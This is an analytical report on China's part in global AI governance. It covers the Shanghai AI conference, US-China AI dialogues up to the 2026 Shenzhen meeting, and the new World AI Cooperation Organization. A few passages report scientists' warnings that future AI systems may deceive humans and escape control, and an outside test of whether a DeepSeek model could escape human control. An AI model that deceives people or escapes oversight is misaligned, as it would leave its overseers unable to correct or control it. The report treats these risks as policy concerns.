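Speakers in Shanghai discussed the worst dangers of AI on the main stage. At the 2025 conference, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said systems that control their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that countries or companies that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but lose some of their ability to oversee it. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, said advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considered Yu's remarks significant because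 CAICT tests models and advises on policy.

Just before the conference opened, scientists from China and the West met in Shanghai and signed a statement saying that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". They asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo.

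In Paris and New Delhi, by contrast, most such discussion took place at side events, and neither declaration described how an advanced model might escape control. On this measure, frontier safety was treated more seriously in Shanghai than at either summit.

The difference is smaller among governments. China also hosted a ministerial meeting at the 2025 conference, with more than 30 other countries and international organisations. The official account emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries, although risk was on the agenda, and Concordia AI noted that the meeting had no immediate results. The same could fairly be said of New Delhi. Safety was also a minority subject at the conference, where it was the focus of 16 of more than 100 smaller forums in 2025, compared with 15 the year before. Several of the starkest warnings in Shanghai came from foreign scientists. China deserves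 credit for inviting them, but their speeches are weak evidence of its policy.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials first met specifically to discuss AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

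Trump revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, on what Fudan University (2026) describes as the first visit by an American president in nine years. Four days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders signed nothing on AI.

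Diplomats and science officials shaped the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators are coordinating the new talks, according to an analysis from Fudan University that cites Reuters. The negotiators already meet often, which makes them a fairly stable channel. The analysis expected them to spend much of their time on export controls.

In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said Beijing and Washington had held "their first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but people also call the Geneva meeting the first.

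Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments afterwards announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one still uses "AI". Neither version explains what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other.

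That gap matters because an alert channel is useless if the government that has the accident stays silent. The old complaint that Beijing hides its accidents is therefore a serious worry here. Washington might stay silent too, if a warning would embarrass an American company or reveal what its newest model can do. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends regular contact before there is an emergency, which seems sensible given the risk of silence on both sides.

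Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The official Chinese account had one line on AI, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). It said the countries should "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep the technology "always under human control". Trump also warned during the talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

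Bessent announced the most specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But so far the new agreement is known only from Bessent's description of the conversation, and the one line on AI in the Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Thorbecke called the agreement "the lowest imaginable bar".

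Talks between trade negotiators may have given China a better place to complain about export controls, but they have not yet brought it relief on chips. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

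### Two governments or dozens

Washington and Beijing can tell each other things that neither would tell a summit. A useful warning about an AI incident, like some test results, might describe a weakness that others could exploit, so no government would want to send it to ninety others. Britain kept China out of the Bletchley Park session on testing partly because testing is intrusive, and it is now one of the subjects Bessent wants to discuss with Beijing.

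Chinese officials would also have more to bring to that discussion than before. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model that included risk tests by outside evaluators, and that DeepSeek had an outside group assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. An analysis she cites found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026.

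Washington and Beijing can also bargain. Either could slow AI development, limit a military use of AI or relax a trade restriction in return for a concession from the other. The summits can't arrange such deals because they exclude military AI, and most of the governments that sign their declarations have no frontier developers to restrain or advanced chips to withhold.

The summits have been more dependable than the direct talks. In the more than two years between the Geneva meeting and the next official talks on AI risk, China attended three summits and kept its seat on the panel advising the *International AI Safety Report*. A summit depends less on whether two presidents get along. It also produces an agreed text and a list of names, so outsiders can check who accepted what, which they can't do with the military agreement that Bessent described.

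Other countries also have a stake. Britain and Singapore test models, France has Mistral, and people almost everywhere use American or Chinese systems. Nothing Washington and Beijing have published obliges them to warn a third country about an incident that could affect it. A summit could at least settle what such a warning should contain, though none has yet.

Settling the most serious questions with Washington alone would also be awkward for China, because Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for equal rights for all countries and a greater voice for developing ones. Beijing therefore has a reason to continue its work at the UN and in Shanghai even if the talks with Washington go well.

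## The World AI Cooperation Organization: rival or complement to the summits

China is also building an international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up. WAICO will have a treaty, a headquarters and a permanent secretariat, all of which the AI summits lack. It could compete with the summits for ministers' time and for the right to speak for poorer countries, or do work that the summits have mostly just endorsed.

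### A year from proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea and spoke of cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* said the timeline, leadership and structure were still unclear.

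The Chinese government said at a press conference on 17 June 2026 that it was speeding up the organisation's establishment, CGTN (2026) reported. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, pointed out that no country had formally announced before the day of the signing that it would join. Twenty-nine governments need time to agree on a treaty, so Chinese diplomats had presumably negotiated with them in private and withheld their names until the ceremony.

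Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other signatories included deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and a senior Kremlin official, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

The next day Xi opened WAIC and called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development". He presented it as China's answer to "the call of the Global South". According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres described it at the same event as a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in 2023.

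WAICO grew out of the Initiative, as Guterres said, but in 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an institution to govern AI, and WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN system. Guterres also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. That argument supports the UN, where every nation already has a seat, at least as well as it supports WAICO.

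Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. In November the Chinese foreign ministry gave the number as 38 and called all of them founding members, but did not identify the latest.

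### What the agreement sets up

The agreement's stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives a fuller outline. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Any state can apparently join. The principles include respect for national sovereignty, as do those of Xi's Initiative.

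SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The organization will help countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will match countries that need AI applications with suppliers and encourage them to develop open-source software together. It will also support the UN's work on AI and development.

The guidelines that Ma described as the first task in 2025 are not among these priorities. Prospective members may have wanted training more than rules, or China may have found that a plan to write rules made it harder to recruit members. The change may not last, since the Council could assign a working group to write the guidelines at any time. Reducing the risks of AI is one of WAICO's general aims, but none of the three priorities involves testing advanced models or preventing loss of control.

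Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry explains in its summary how members will vote, who will pay, or how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. The voting rules and funding will largely determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the other members could outvote China. If the Council works by consensus, any member could block a decision. China will have influence under either rule if it pays for most of the Secretariat.

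A government that signs a treaty of this kind normally has to ratify it before it is bound. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify it and would now work to get the organisation running, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. In late 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members, one known ratification and no record of activity.

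*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (Economic Daily, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, presented China's ratification in less than four months as proof of the country's sincerity. But one would expect the country that proposed and hosts an organisation to ratify first. Ratification by Brazil or Indonesia would be better evidence that members want more from WAICO than to attend its ceremony. The commentary also described AI governance as badly fragmented, which is an odd argument for adding another organisation.

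### A permanent seat and a rotating host

China's access to the summits depends on each host, but it always hosts WAICO itself. If membership is really open to any state, China has given up the power to choose who attends, which Britain used at Bletchley Park. Its advantages as host more likely lie in staffing, money and the choice of projects.

The Secretariat is probably the organization's most useful difference from the summits, which have no permanent staff to keep projects like New Delhi's playbooks and platforms going after the delegates leave. A secretariat can run the same training course for years and check whether people attend.

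WAICO's treaty seems to deal mainly with the organisation itself. The published summaries include no requirement that members test models, report accidents or change their laws. Members may therefore have promised no more about their conduct on AI than the governments that endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration.

WAICO's design also gives companies and independent scientists a smaller role than the summits do. Its members are states, and the observers SESEC describes are states and intergovernmental organisations. This suits China's long-standing preference for bodies centred on governments. It would be a drawback for work on frontier AI, because companies build the models and know the most about them.

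SESEC calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, an older grouping tied to the OECD. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, so governments evidently don't have to choose between the two.

### Counting the founders

One way to test whether WAICO is a rival camp is to compare its 29 original signatories, all of which SESEC names, with the countries on the summit lists. The table's last column gives the number of matches expected from drawing 29 of the UN's 193 members at random.

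| List | Countries on it | WAICO founders among them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 4: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya | 4 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | 2: Indonesia, Kenya | 4 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 9: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa | 9 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 | 1: Kenya | 1 |

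Twenty of the 29 founders, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Ethiopia, are on none of these lists. None of the eight countries that signed at the end of July are on them either. China has therefore brought into AI diplomacy many governments that the first three summits did not reach.

Among poorer countries, the overlap between the summit lists and WAICO's founders is larger than chance would predict. The overall totals are close to chance because rich countries fill most of the places on the summit lists and hardly any of them founded WAICO. By a loose count, about twenty of the Paris signatories are developing or middle-income countries, and nine of those were WAICO founders. That is nearly half, compared with perhaps a sixth of the developing countries that did not sign in Paris. The numbers are small and the categories rough, but poorer countries already active in AI diplomacy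 seem to have been more likely to join WAICO, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were a refuge for governments that reject the summits.

Overlap with the New Delhi list would be less informative. ANI's *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026) reported 91 signatories, almost half the world's governments, so about thirteen of 29 countries chosen at random could be expected to be on the list.

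Absence from the lists is also weak evidence of what a government thinks. Britain invited fewer than thirty countries to Bletchley Park, so most of WAICO's founders had no chance to sign there. A government may also have joined WAICO for reasons unrelated to the summits. Brazil, for example, has been expanding its ties with China in cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), and joining may have been an easy way to please an important partner.

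Kenya is the best example of a government that sees no conflict between WAICO and the summits. It has endorsed all three summit texts in the table and joined both the institute network and WAICO. Kazakhstan is the only WAICO founder that also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, according to the lists in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended WAICO's launch in Shanghai and said it could become a leading institution in global AI.

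### The case for rivalry

SESEC makes the most direct case that WAICO is a rival. It sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese work to "shape an alternative governance architecture, rather than accepting existing rules", and compares it to China's Belt and Road Initiative. It asks whether an organisation open to everyone will produce real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

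The summits have produced few rules for China to reject, and China endorsed three of their four main texts. The worry about standards is more convincing, because standards can spread through training and equipment without a vote. If WAICO teaches engineers in thirty countries to build on Chinese open models and check them with Chinese tests, those tests may become normal there. The network of AI safety institutes is writing its own guidance on testing, and Kenya is the only WAICO founder with a say in it. Chinese experts complained in Paris that the network would create de facto rules without China, and WAICO could likewise create them without most of the network's members.

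WAICO's agenda also overlaps with the summits' agendas, but much more with the recent ones than the early ones. Capacity-building, affordable access and open-source software were prominent at the New Delhi summit and are now WAICO's main business. WAICO's priorities include nothing equivalent to the early summits' work on frontier AI, so the two would have had little to compete over if the summits had kept to that subject.

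WAICO and the summits may also compete for attention. The 2026 Shanghai conference attracted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some coverage presented WAICO as a beginning, despite the previous three years of summits. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, called it "a first step in global AI governance".

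Ministers can visit Shanghai one summer and Geneva the following year, so the rivalry between WAICO and the summits is easy to overstate. But many of WAICO's members are small governments with one or two officials working on AI, and they face a harder choice.

### The case for a complement

Chinese officials present WAICO as an addition to existing institutions. Ma told a UN meeting in September 2025 that it could complement the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue, as AI Safety in China reported, but he was talking about the UN, not the summits. Airlangga Hartarto, the Indonesian minister who signed the agreement, told reporters that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities. His government wants technology from both sides, so it has reason to hope the two are compatible.

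The best argument on this side is that China offers practical help. Poorer countries at the summits have repeatedly asked for training, computing power and models they can adapt, and have mostly received statements of principle. Starr reports that China is offering 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, Africa, the Arab states and Latin America, and wider access to Mazu, its AI system for early weather warnings.

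These offers are useful but modest. If the training places all went to the 37 founding members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. It is also unclear how much of this WAICO will run. China could offer the same courses and weather data directly, and it already promotes capacity-building through the UN. WAICO will add little to Chinese aid unless other members contribute money and expertise, or recipients get a real say in what it offers.

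WAICO's members want different things from it. Angga Raka Prabowo, an Indonesian deputy minister, called it "not merely a consultative forum" and expects it to bring "equitable technology transfer". Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, hopes to use it to promote Russian AI abroad. A platform for matching supply with demand will suit Russia's search for customers better than Indonesia's aim of learning how to make the technology.

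WAICO also gives a place to countries that the early summits left out, though this advantage has been smaller since the New Delhi summit, which was open to far more of them. WAICO can still offer them continuity, because a country that joins keeps its seat on the Council whoever hosts the next summit.

### The case that it will matter little

There are still reasons to doubt that WAICO will be important. Apart from China, the only signatories in the top thirty of the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by AI capacity that Starr cites, are Malaysia, Brazil and Russia, and none of them is above 24th place. The United States is not a member, so WAICO can't settle anything about the American models that much of the world uses. The number of countries that signed was less than a third of the number of delegations at the conference, although some delegations came from organisations that could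 not have joined.

SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. But population statistics put their share of the world's people nearer two-fifths, and more than 40% of those people live in China.

China had more success with an earlier organisation, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France, Germany and India. Those governments wanted a share in financing Asian infrastructure, which the bank offered, and Britain joined despite American objections. None of those four countries was among WAICO's first 37 members. The comparison is a little unfair to WAICO, because governments in 2026 were much more suspicious of Chinese technology than they had been of a Chinese bank.

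Weak members are a serious problem for an organisation that aims to govern AI, but less so for one devoted to capacity-building, since they are the ones who need it. WAICO could therefore be valuable in Laos or Lesotho and still have almost no effect on how companies build the most advanced models. That seems the most likely outcome given its present priorities, but WAICO has no track record, so this prediction could easily be wrong.

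### Washington, Brussels and New Delhi

In September 2025, two months after Li's proposal and before anyone had signed, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He was not referring specifically to WAICO. His objection would certainly apply if WAICO tried to write rules, but much less clearly if it ran training courses and shared weather data. In practice, the United States has responded by offering partners an alternative through Pax Silica and its AI export programme.

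None of the 37 countries that SESEC names belongs to the EU. Serbia, which hopes to join the EU, signed on the first day and Georgia two weeks later. SESEC is a European project, so its analysis gives some idea of how specialists in Europe see WAICO, though it does not represent the European Commission's position. The analysis treats WAICO as significant because of its size, but draws no firm conclusion about its purpose. European governments may find it awkward to work closely with an organisation whose members include Russia, Belarus and Iran.

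India's absence matters most for the question of who speaks for developing countries. India had already joined Pax Silica, and joining WAICO would have meant entering a Shanghai-based organisation on a subject where India wants to lead. But India was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so Chinese sponsorship alone doesn't rule out Indian membership. Xi's visit to New Delhi in September 2026 also makes a later decision to join less far-fetched than it would have been in 2023.

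By contrast, seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, had signed by the end of July. The Philippines and Singapore, the two members that belong to Pax Silica, were among the four that had not.

### The Geneva summit in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. As of early December 2026, neither the Swiss government nor Beijing appears to have announced anything about Chinese participation. China's attendance at Bletchley Park and New Delhi was also uncertain until shortly before those summits. An invitation is likely, because China has attended every summit so far and both countries joined the declarations at Bletchley Park and in Paris.

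The rank of China's delegate may be harder to interpret than before. If China sends a vice minister to Geneva, that could mean Beijing now prefers its own organisation, or just that it regards the summits as the science ministry's business, as it apparently did in 2023 and 2026. How the summit hosts and WAICO treat each other would be more informative. The UN and the OECD have taken part in earlier summits, and the Swiss hosts could invite WAICO's Secretariat on the same terms. WAICO's Council could admit Switzerland as an observer without asking it to join.
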